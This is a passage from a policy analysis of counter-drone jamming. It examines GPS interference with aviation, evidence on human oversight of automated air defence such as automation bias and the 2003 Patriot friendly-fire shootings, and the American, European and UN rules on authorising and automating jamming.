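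American figures are much lower. IBTimes UK cites a pilots' association that counted 4 disruptions in the continental United States in 2020, 50 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The units differ, because one disruption can affect many flights. The US Government Accountability Office's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) describes a spoofing incident around Dallas in 2022 that delayed more than 230 departures. The office also found that the FAA has no equipment to detect interference as it happens and can investigate only after a report, so the American count probably misses some cases.

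These figures should not go into the decision rule as an estimate of K, because none of the counts separates jamming aimed at drones from jamming aimed at missiles, spoofing, or interference meant to disturb aviation. Some of the interference does come from counter-drone jamming in the broad sense, since Hunt writes that its intended targets are typically drones and missiles. Most of the 900 daily flights are near conflict zones, and there is no evidence that the kind of equipment a police force or airport would buy affected them.

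The effects of the interference on crews are better documented than its sources. False satellite positions can trigger a "pull up" warning in an aircraft at a safe height, and one pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes switch such alarms off. Ron Hay, president of an international pilots' federation, worries that crews will lose trust in the warnings. A crew that has learned to ignore a false warning may also ignore a real one, even after the jamming has ended.

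The crash of an Azerbaijan Airlines jet on 25 December 2024, which killed at least 38 of the 67 people on board, was more directly connected with drone defence. The crew encountered electronic interference near Grozny in Russia, lost GPS and gave up trying to land after two attempts in fog. President Putin later said that Russian missiles aimed at a Ukrainian drone had exploded near the aircraft. Figuet does not regard the interference as the primary cause, but he and Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation think it prevented the jet from landing at Grozny. If Putin's account is right, the missile crew had identified its target correctly, and the main failure was in coordination, because an airliner was flying where air defences were firing.

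### Who jammed the flights to Schiphol?

On a Monday in November 2026, probably the 9th, pilots of seven aircraft bound for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport reported GPS trouble. All landed safely using other systems. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports that Figuet's tracking site, GPSWise, put the number affected at around fifty, over about twenty minutes. Some of the fifty may have been going elsewhere, but the difference between the two figures suggests that counts based on pilots' reports can be far too low.

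Dutch air traffic control considers jamming likely but has not established the cause. Another tracking site, Hexbird, found signs of a jammer at sea level, between 150 and 200 kilometres north of the island of Texel. The horizon limits the reach of a low-lying jammer, so analysts can narrow down its location from the heights and positions at which aircraft lose or keep the signal. By EUROCONTROL's formula, an aircraft over Texel would be in direct line of a transmitter 150 kilometres away only above about 1,300 metres, and of one 200 kilometres away only above about 2,400 metres.

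The flight data do not show who was operating the jammer. Six Russian-flagged ships were in the area, and three may have belonged to a convoy carrying weapons under naval escort. Nobody has shown that any of them transmitted jamming signals. Even if one did, this would be a counter-drone incident only if its crew was protecting the convoy from drones. Testing equipment or deliberately disturbing air traffic would look much the same in the flight data.

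The FAA could trace the interference at Reagan airport to equipment it had approved for a known operator, whereas the Dutch authorities have no such approval record for a ship at sea. Their digital infrastructure agency is investigating, but without a recording of the signal or access to the ship, it may be unable to tell whether a person or an automatic system started the jammer.

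## Studies of people who supervise automated air defence

Many security forces rely on a human in or on the loop to prevent wrong jamming decisions. No published experiment appears to have tested whether human oversight improves these decisions. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who sorted aircraft or radar contacts on a screen under time pressure, and from reviews of incidents in which missile crews shot down friendly aircraft.

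### How good the person's check has to be

In the earlier example of 10,000 tracks, only about 9 per cent of the system's alarms were real. Suppose an operator examines every alarm before the jammer starts, and approves 87 per cent of the real ones and 4.6 per cent of the false ones. The operator would approve about 8.3 real alarms and 4.6 false ones, so 64 per cent of the approved alarms would be real. That is about twice the 31 per cent at which jamming became worthwhile.

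An operator who approves everything leaves the share at 9 per cent. Rejecting half of the false alarms raises it only to 14 per cent, and reaching 31 per cent requires rejecting at least 82 per cent of them.

The calculation assumes that the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. This is optimistic if both rely on the same radar track, because a bird that looks like a drone to the software may also look like one to the operator. Phoning the event's organisers is a more independent check.

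### Sorting radar contacts against the clock

The approval rates in that example come from a radar-screen experiment by Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*. Volunteers clicked on moving dots to see details such as speed, altitude and origin, then followed a decision tree to label each object hostile or non-hostile. Anyone who followed the tree without error would catch 87 per cent of the hostile objects and mislabel 4.6 per cent of the non-hostile ones.

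In preliminary tests, participants took 9 to 15 seconds per object on average. At that pace an operator could classify two or three drones in the concert team's 30 seconds. A drone at 50 metres per second would cover the same 450 metres in 9 seconds, barely enough time to classify one. The response cycle Volkov and colleagues set as a target is shorter still, at five seconds. Professional operators with a better display may be faster, but they may also have to check things the decision tree left out, such as who else is using the spectrum.

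The first experiment gave participants 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects in each two-minute round, and the software randomly labelled any they did not get to. The results were within 10 percentage points of the predictions of a simple model in which a person spends 12 seconds on each object and so finishes at most 10. In that model, going from 9 objects to 15 lowers the share of hostile objects caught from 87 to 75 per cent and raises the share of harmless ones wrongly labelled from 4.6 to about 20 per cent.

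If the model is right, overloaded operators fail mainly because they never get to some of the objects. In a real system, whether those objects were jammed would depend on whether the human was in the loop (the system jams only with approval) or on the loop (it jams unless the human stops it), rather than on chance. That choice therefore matters more as the operator gets busier.

These results probably overstate how well the participants performed, because the researchers discarded the data of the 10 people, out of 28, who had completed less than 55 per cent of their tasks. An employer could also reject slow candidates, but would still have to plan for fast operators performing badly on some days.

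In the second experiment, which had 14 valid participants, software sorted batches of 30 objects with a cruder decision tree and referred some of them to a person. One method always referred seven, regardless of the evidence about each object. The other chose the objects for which a human answer was most likely to reduce the expected loss from errors. The second method did better, by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance. In separate simulations it cut the loss by at least 15 per cent.

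The experiment did not test the software working alone, so it gives good evidence about which cases to refer to a person but weaker evidence about how much the person adds.

Automation can also free an operator for other work. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants chose the most dangerous enemy target and a friendly unit to engage it. When the software recommended a single best option, participants responded faster on a separate communications task. When the software was unreliable, their choices were significantly less accurate. The experiment is only indirect evidence about jamming, but a concert team also has to talk to the police and the organisers while watching the screen.

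### Following wrong advice and ignoring correct alarms

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It can make people act on a false alarm, or do nothing because the machine has raised no alarm.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured the first kind of error in 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

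In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. The advice was wrong in only about half of those trials. When it was wrong, the rates were an estimated 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, based on a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, skill at the task and knowledge of AI. Operators who approved false alarms at the cadets' rate would be well inside the 18 per cent limit calculated above, and those who did so at the public's rate would be right at it.

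Real operators could easily do worse, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator who sees an alarm first has no earlier judgement to defend. The comparison between the groups is also imperfect, because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training caused the difference but accept that they cannot prove it.

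The public sample came from a larger survey experiment with 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They found that automation bias was greatest among people who knew a little about AI and lower among those who knew a lot. A short briefing on how the software works could therefore do some harm if it makes operators more confident without showing them where the software fails.

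People can also reject good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, but these figures are probably much too high. They count every trial in which the advice was right and the participant did not switch. Judging by the number of trials analysed, these seem to include trials in which the participant already agreed with the advice and had no reason to switch.

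A more likely problem for counter-drone teams is that operators stop responding to correct alarms because most earlier ones were false. In the example with 10,000 tracks, an operator who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 91 per cent of the time. Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026), in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, warn that false alarms tire operators and make them worse at telling threats from harmless objects, but they give no figures. Nobody appears to have published measurements of this effect in counter-drone operators.

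Crews have also made fatal mistakes by overruling a machine. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented failures of supervision involve Patriot, a US Army missile system that can engage both aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The system had misclassified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and a false detection of a ballistic missile led to the loss of the F/A-18.

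The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found several causes. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot units had weak links to other radars and sometimes even to their own headquarters. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The panel recommended giving operators more control.

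Patriot made two mistakes in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, but those two made up 18 per cent of its engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The same base-rate problem makes most drone alarms false. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a jammer's error rate per flight, but the share of its activations that are mistakes would be more useful to a police chief who wants to know what happens when it switches on.

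*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and took part in the laboratory's review. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile, found the F/A-18 and destroyed it.

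The commanders had therefore added a human check, and the officer used it, but the control did something the officer did not intend. An Army board recommended a reprimand, saying the officer could have ended the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and the board was judging with hindsight.

Hawley argues more broadly that people are very poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. The Army general who asked for the review described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who rarely do the task themselves also lose the skill they need when they have to step in. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened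 officers' ability to track everything else in the air.

Hawley writes that the Army later added oversight and taught crews to question the software's classifications. He says training was still too short, though, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Much of this is one person's testimony, and Hawley had warned the Army about automation as early as 1992, so he has some stake in being right. But the Defense Science Board agrees on the main points about trust and automatic operation.

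### How the operator's job shrank

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that Patriot is part of a wider pattern. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft, including Iran Air 655, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. They write that as engineers automated more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, which left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator has little to do until the software makes a rare mistake, and then has to recognise it within seconds.

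Bode and Watts also argue that armed forces have come to treat this reduced role as normal without openly deciding that it should be. For control to be meaningful, operators need to understand how the system selects targets, where it is weak, and what is happening around them. They also need to be able to question the software's choice and abort the engagement. Bode and Watts consider thorough training necessary but not sufficient.

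Their cases cannot show how often supervisors catch mistakes, because they chose systems that had failed. The *Vincennes* is also an awkward example of too much trust in a machine if the crew did reject a correct identification. It does fit their broader point that a person under pressure may be unable to understand the system's output.

### What carries over from missiles to jamming

Counter-drone operators, like air defence crews, rarely face real attacks and get bored. A police team at a stadium may guard dozens of events without meeting a hostile drone. Confusing a system's modes is dangerous in both jobs. If a jammer's automatic mode stays on while the transmitter is on standby, an officer who "arms" the transmitter as a precaution may start jamming at once.

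Hawley says that ballistic missile engagements are too fast and too complex for a person to take part directly. Counter-drone operators have more time, and even the concert team has 30 seconds. The case for automatic missile defence is therefore a poor argument for automatically jamming a single quadcopter.

An operator can also undo some jamming, unlike a missile hit. If the operator stops the jammer while a harmless drone is still waiting for its control link to return, the pilot may regain control. But people may approve jamming more readily because the stakes are lower, so wrong jamming could be much more frequent than wrong missile launches.

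Operators following a check modelled on Patriot would mostly verify that the target was real, but before approving a jammer they also have to know whether there is a hospital or an aircraft approach path in the beam.

### The case for taking people out of the last step

In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, published in the journal of Romania's Land Forces Academy, Grigoraș and Mușat (2025) argue for more automation. They say that having operators examine each radar track by hand and activate each defence separately is slow and prone to error, and lets a swarm get through while the operator is still dealing with the first few drones.

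One proposal would keep a person in charge of identification, with AI to speed it up. Once that person confirmed that a target was hostile, the software would choose a countermeasure and use it without further approval. Dominicus similarly recommends that the next generation of systems move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop.

Kaza and colleagues' timings support the complaint about speed. At 12 seconds per drone, one operator would need two minutes for ten drones, and a team with only 30 seconds would lose. But the Romanian paper reports no experiment, and its claim that the software would work "completely free of human error" is too strong. Engineers write the software and officers choose its settings, and both contributed to the result in the F/A-18 case.

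However, confirmation of this kind may become a formality. If an operator has 30 seconds to confirm ten targets, each gets three seconds, a quarter of the time that people needed in the experiment. Hawley complains that the Army's requirement for "positive human control" has sometimes meant little more than having somebody at the console. Peter Lee and two other academics, writing about Europe's proposed "drone wall" of sensors and weapons, say that combining high autonomy with meaningful human control is difficult. They say people should make the key decisions before, during and after the use of force, which leaves more room for oversight than a single last-moment approval.

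The Romanian argument for automation, like Indrajaal's, is strongest against a military swarm. Nearly all the drones in it may be hostile, so a person who checked each one would find few mistakes to correct. The argument would be harder to judge for a swarm over a crowded city, where the defenders would have little time and the jamming could do a lot of harm.

### Showing the operator what the software does not know

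Doroftei and colleagues at Belgium's Royal Military Academy drew lessons about screen design from trials of several counter-drone systems. They recommend a cone around the predicted path, a symbol that fades as a track ages, and a simple confidence marker. One click should point a camera at the drone, and alarms should arrive with the latest picture, the radio identification and a short history of the track. Grouping repeated alarms keeps a single noisy track from filling the screen.

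They write that some of these features had a clear, measurable effect on speed, but publish no measurements, participant numbers or controlled comparison. The advice is plausible and comes from people who watched operators at work, but a buyer cannot tell from it how many seconds a prediction cone saves.

Kahn and colleagues' results show that operators may need training to use such cues. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. The public barely distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). However, the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the label carried no information about accuracy. The result shows that cadets pay attention to such labels, so a misleading one could lead them to wrong answers.

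Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding automation surprise*, offer indirect evidence from people who fly drones. They interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones about occasions when they stepped in during automated flight, and the pilots talked about display indications more than any other factor. In three of the nine cases in which the pilot acted first, the aircraft had developed a fault that the system had not yet reported. A supervisor can therefore sometimes catch a fault before the system reports it, although the researchers asked only about events that did not end in a crash.

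An approval screen should also offer alternatives, because a single button marked "approve" makes it much easier to agree without thinking. Dominicus wants software to recommend a countermeasure for each target while weighing possible collateral damage. For the concert team, a useful screen might show a 26 per cent chance that the drone will fly over the crowd, a warning that the northern jammer's beam crosses a hospital, and three other options: waiting, sending police to the pilot, or using the western jammer.

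### Limits set in advance

Planners can make part of the decision in advance, when they are under less pressure, by approving a zone and a period in which the system may jam. A longer period makes a wrong jamming more likely. Suppose 100 harmless tracks cross the zone during a four-hour concert, and the system has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly jamming each one. Approval for the whole concert carries a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrong jamming, compared with about 2 per cent for a five-minute approval given in response to suspicious activity.

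An automatic time limit would stop the jammer after, say, a minute unless the operator renewed it. This would protect other users of the spectrum if the operator was distracted or forgot that the jammer was on, but it may also let the pilot of a hovering hostile drone regain control. A warning a few seconds before the limit would help, and planners could allow longer for a drone that somebody has positively identified as armed.

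Both kinds of limit restrict what the system can do even if the operator does nothing. No published experiment appears to have tested either kind with counter-drone operators.

A stop control depends much more on the person, who has to notice the mistake in time to use it. Patriot operators could halt an automatic engagement or even abort a missile in flight, but this saved neither aircraft. With jamming, the first person to notice may be an air traffic controller or a nurse whose equipment has failed, while the switch is in a van outside the stadium. A request to stop can take minutes to get through, as it did in the New Mexico case. A direct line to the operator, tested before the event, might help more than a larger stop button.

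| Design | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Showing uncertainty | Doroftei and colleagues' trials | Reported benefit, no published figures |
| Passing selected cases to a person | Kaza and colleagues' experiment, 14 participants | Lower cost of errors than a fixed number of referrals |
| Approving a zone and period | No known test with counter-drone operators | Unknown |
| Automatic time limit | No known test with counter-drone operators | Unknown |
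| Stop control | Patriot in 2003 | Did not prevent either shooting |

### Planted errors and records

Real attacks are too rare to reveal whether an operator is checking the AI's output properly. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes that organisations plant mistakes in an AI system's output and see whether people report them. In its military example, an operator who misses obvious errors in a threat analysis may be relying on the AI too much, and a checklist is one possible remedy. The paper reports no results from such a drill. A counter-drone team would have to run it with the transmitter disconnected, so that a missed error could not cause real jamming.

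Records make the drills more useful. Doroftei and colleagues recommend storing sensor data and operators' actions on one timeline, with the operator's reason for dismissing any alarm. They also want operators to be able to replay the last 15 to 30 seconds during an incident, although a team with only 30 seconds to decide would hardly have time to watch all of it.

A supervisor could use such a log to see how many planted false alarms each operator approved and how long each approval took. An operator who approved 30 of 100 would be well above the 18 per cent limit in the example, and their approval would be too weak a check to justify jamming. If the approvals took two seconds each, a longer decision window or fewer alarms might help more than further reminders to stay vigilant.

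## The authorisation that law and military rules require

Whether a jammer may lawfully transmit depends on who may jam, who must approve the particular use, and whether a machine may start the transmission. National laws cover who may jam in the most detail. They contain much less on approving a particular use and almost nothing on machines starting a transmission, so the main rules on automatic jamming are in military policy.

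### The American ban and the federal exceptions

In the United States, the Communications Act prohibits anyone from wilfully interfering with licensed or federal government radio communications. It also restricts the sale and use of jamming equipment, except equipment used by the federal government. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates civilian use of the spectrum, enforces these rules. A stadium owner therefore may not jam a drone overhead, even if it looks dangerous. Bringing the drone down could also be a federal crime, because American law treats drones as aircraft.

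Congress has made exceptions for named departments. Section 124n of title 6 of the US Code, enacted in 2018, covers the departments of Justice and Homeland Security. It sets aside several criminal laws for staff whose duties include protecting people or places, and lets them track a drone, disrupt its control link, seize it or destroy it. The department must be authorised to protect the site or event, and the drone must pose a "credible threat", which each department defines in consultation with the transport secretary. The departments must also coordinate with the FAA if their actions might affect aviation safety.

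Section 130i of title 10 gives the Defense Department a similar power inside the United States. When Congress passed it in 2016, it covered only sites connected with nuclear deterrence, missile defence and military space operations. Congress has since lengthened the list, and a commander has to know whether it now includes the base. The Energy Department has its own power to protect nuclear sites.

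These exceptions can expire. Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026) reports that the defence act for 2026 extended the powers of the two civilian departments through 2028.

### State and local police

Before that act, state and local police, much like the stadium owner, faced legal risk if they tried to jam or intercept a threatening drone, according to JD Supra's *SAFER SKIES Act Gives States Power to Block Drone Risks*. Congress included the SAFER SKIES Act in the defence act, and President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025. The SAFER SKIES Act lets state, local, tribal and territorial police forces and prison authorities detect, track, seize, disable or destroy drones that pose a credible threat, as Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority* explains.

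Fox Rothschild's *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that police need training from the Department of Homeland Security and equipment approved by both that department and the Defense Department before they can use this power. Certified officers may then take the steps "necessary to mitigate a credible threat" to people, critical infrastructure, prisons or large public gatherings. The word "necessary" could matter in court, because it would be hard to argue that officers had to jam a drone if they could have reached its pilot in time, as federal agents often did at the Super Bowl.

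DroneLife notes that the act also requires the two civilian departments to write regulations for the police, in coordination with the defence and transport departments. The civilian departments issued an interim rule on 1 July 2026, during the World Cup. The FCC acted the next day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). CTIA, the American mobile-phone industry's trade association, has since objected that an FCC ruling departs from the commission's own interpretation of jamming. It has asked FCC staff for a conclusion consistent with past court decisions.

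CTIA has a commercial interest in the dispute, but its members and their customers would also bear part of the collateral harm (K in the decision rule). Federal counter-drone teams are few and usually work at major events, whereas the United States has thousands of police forces. If even a small share of those forces became certified, mobile networks could be jammed far more often, by operators with much less practice.

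### What the aviation and spectrum authorities can do

On 9 November 2026 the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced an agreement on testing and deploying counter-drone equipment. MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety* reports that they will share test data and work with the FAA and the FCC. The FAA will assess the safety risks of proposed systems, identify unsafe conditions and recommend ways to reduce the danger.

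The departments did not publish the agreement. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) reports that, according to the press release, the FAA can take its own protective measures if it wants more protection, including restricting airspace. That is different from a veto, because if a department insisted on using a jammer that worried the FAA, the FAA could apparently keep aircraft away from it but might be unable to stop the jamming. Airspace restrictions are practical around a remote stretch of border but much less so around a busy airport.

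An assessment before deployment would also not have been enough to prevent the false collision warnings at Reagan airport, which the FAA traced to approved equipment on the wrong settings. To prevent that kind of mistake, the FAA would need to know when an operator switches the equipment on and how it is set.

### Approving a particular use

Under Section 124n, the attorney general or the homeland security secretary authorises staff, and somebody at the site then judges whether the drone is a credible threat. A senior official does not have to approve each use. This is sensible when the team has 30 seconds to act, but it makes the legal test depend on the judgement of an officer who may know the drone's path but not its purpose.

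Military commanders are under growing pressure to approve requests to use counter-drone capabilities. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 5 November in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of such requests as a "risk of inaction" and report each case to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. The memo is mainly about the slow process of buying and fielding equipment, which may well need to be faster.

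If commanders also applied the instruction to individual uses, the log would cover only one side of the decision. In the earlier example, about 9 per cent of alarms were real. With L = 100, H = 20, K = 5 and q = 0.6, jamming in response to an alarm would prevent an expected 5.4 units of loss and cause an expected 23.2 units of harm. An officer who refused to jam would be right by a wide margin, but the log would show only a risk of inaction. A second entry for jamming that hit a harmless drone or disturbed other users would make the record much more useful.

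### Directive 3000.09 and automatic jamming

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapon systems, contains the fullest American rules on whether a machine may start a weapon. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if a supervisor can override it. A jammer with a human on the loop is therefore autonomous, while one that jams only the drone an operator has selected is semi-autonomous.

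The directive covers lethal, non-lethal and non-kinetic force (force that works without physical impact), so it can apply to a jammer. The January 2023 version appears to be the latest, although its terms are in dispute. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update.

An autonomous weapon normally needs a senior review. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials have to approve it before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists several exemptions, two of which matter most for jammers:

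- Autonomous weapons that an operator supervises, if they engage equipment and not people, and defend installations or crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks".
- Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment "in accordance with DOD Directive 3000.03E", the Pentagon's policy on non-lethal weapons.

A gun that automatically shoots down drones is exempt from the review only if an operator supervises it. The exemption for non-kinetic force does not mention supervision, so a jammer might be exempt even without an operator watching.

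Jammers may not qualify for this exemption. According to FAS's *DoD Policy on Non-Lethal Weapons, and Other New Directives*, the non-lethal weapons policy does not apply to electronic warfare, the military category that includes jamming. This could mean that a jammer cannot be used "in accordance with" the policy, so it needs the senior review unless another exemption applies. It could also mean that the policy places no demands on jammers, so they meet the condition.

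The history of the text favours the second reading. In an older version of 3000.09, the Department of Defense gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example of the exempt force, and it already referred to the same non-lethal weapons policy. The drafters evidently thought some jamming qualified. But the 2023 wording that DefenseScoop reports has no such example, and "some forms" did not necessarily include every jammer.

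A fixed jammer at a staffed base may not depend on this point, because it can use the other exemption if an operator supervises it and it defends against time-critical attacks. The point matters more for a jammer that works unsupervised or protects something other than a staffed installation or a vehicle with people on board.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" demands

Weapons exempt from the senior review must still comply with the rest of the directive. Developers must design every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government said that the right level can differ between weapons, settings and functions of the same weapon, and that judgement does not require manual control.

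The phrase therefore does not require a person to approve each use. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 version, notes that the term "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. The 2023 version did not add a human-in-the-loop requirement.

The directive does set some firmer conditions. Testers must check the system under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. The system must complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. Trained operators must be able to understand the display and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Military lawyers must also review the weapon.

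Suppose a base commander approves automatic jamming for one hour in a sector that faces empty desert. A drone enters the sector, the jammer starts, and the drone flies round towards a town. If the system followed the drone with its beam, it would exceed the commander's intention, so it should stop jamming or request new approval. The case is harder if the beam stays in the sector but the interference reaches aircraft 100 kilometres away. The commander intended the direction and the hour, but may not have considered the distance. To exercise judgement over the effect, the commander needs a map of the affected airspace before approving the jamming.

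### Should jammers escape the senior review?

There are good reasons for the exemption. The non-lethal weapons policy describes such weapons as having "relatively reversible effects", and mistaken jamming is usually easier to undo than a mistaken missile launch. Reviews by officials at that level also take time, while drone makers can change their products within months. If the Pentagon treated every automatic jammer like a new missile, some bases would probably wait a long time for protection.

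The exemption's main weakness is that it depends on the kind of force and the intended target, but not on who else the force affects. Jamming reaches far beyond the drone, and although it is non-lethal towards the drone, it could cause a fatal crash if an aircraft lost its navigation at night near mountains.

Similar exemptions have attracted criticism. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version had made an armed robot dog easier to develop, because it exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and target only equipment. His example shows how a defensive exemption can cover more weapons than its name suggests, though it has little to do with jamming.

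The exemption seems reasonable for a jammer that breaks control links within a few hundred metres of a base, particularly if the FAA has tested it. It is much harder to defend for automatic jamming of satellite navigation over a wide area. The Pentagon could make the review depend on the size of the affected area, which engineers can calculate before the jammer is switched on. A jammer that affects only a small area would be exempt, while one that could disturb an airliner at cruising height would need review. Commanders would have a good case for an exception during a war, when civilian flights have left the area.

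### Civilian rules on AI in the United States

The police have no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. The Department of Homeland Security revised its general AI policy in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department still prohibits staff from relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches or seizures. The department also requires human oversight when AI output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as health, safety or critical infrastructure.

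MeriTalk does not mention jamming, but both rules could apply to it. Taking control of a drone looks like a seizure, and jamming near a hospital could affect health and safety. But the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement, including the prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objects in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". The waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, and officials must document their reasons. The policy governs the department's own use of AI, so it would not bind a city police force that bought an automatic jammer.

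### Britain and France

In Britain, too, the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 makes it an offence to use equipment to interfere with radio communications. However, the Police Act 1997 allows a chief constable or another designated senior officer to authorise interference with property or radio signals if they believe it is necessary and proportionate. The Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 widened this power for offences involving drones.

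A written authorisation can last three months, and an officer can give an urgent one orally for up to 72 hours. An authorisation usually covers an operation rather than each drone. A chief constable could sign one for a concert weeks ahead, and the team would decide on the night whether a particular drone falls within its terms. The proportionality requirement gives planners a reason to include limits on sectors, power and duration in the application, since the senior officer can weigh these calmly and the operator probably cannot.

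The Armed Forces Bill, which the British government introduced in January 2026, proposed a specific power for the armed forces to stop drones around defence sites.

French law prohibits jammers in its code on posts and electronic communications, with an exception for public order, defence, national security and the justice system. Since 2021, the internal security code has also allowed state services to disable a drone's radio equipment to counter an imminent threat or to prevent flight over a prohibited area, as long as the jamming is strictly necessary and proportionate. The prohibited-area ground is easier to apply than the American "credible threat" test, because a radar can show that a drone is about to cross a boundary, but it also makes it easier to jam a lost hobbyist's drone. The proportionality condition is therefore the main protection for that hobbyist and for other people's receivers.

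### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The human-oversight duty in the EU's AI Act probably does not apply to most counter-drone systems, because the act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever the user is. A jammer that only the French army uses is therefore outside the act. If police use the same product for ordinary public security, the exclusion no longer covers that use.

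The act's oversight duty applies only to "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses in policing is about people, for example assessing the risk that somebody will offend or judging the reliability of evidence, and does not include recognising and jamming drones. The list for critical infrastructure includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not airports. A system that protected a power station from drones might arguably be such a component, but an identical one at an airport would not be on the list.

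AI can also be high-risk as part of a product that other EU laws regulate, such as radio equipment. But the EU's radio equipment law excludes equipment used exclusively for public security or defence, and this exclusion would cover most police jammers. Lawyers could dispute whether it covers a dual-use product, and no court appears to have decided the point.

Where the duty applies, developers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. These requirements resemble the lessons from the Patriot shootings. They do not require anyone to approve each action, so a system with a human on the loop could satisfy them.

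The duty is also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. An airport police force that installs an automatic jammer in December 2026 must therefore rely on national law for any rule about human approval.

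### The United Nations talks

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent three years on a set of elements for a possible agreement and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told a preparatory meeting that the group had recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work would continue.

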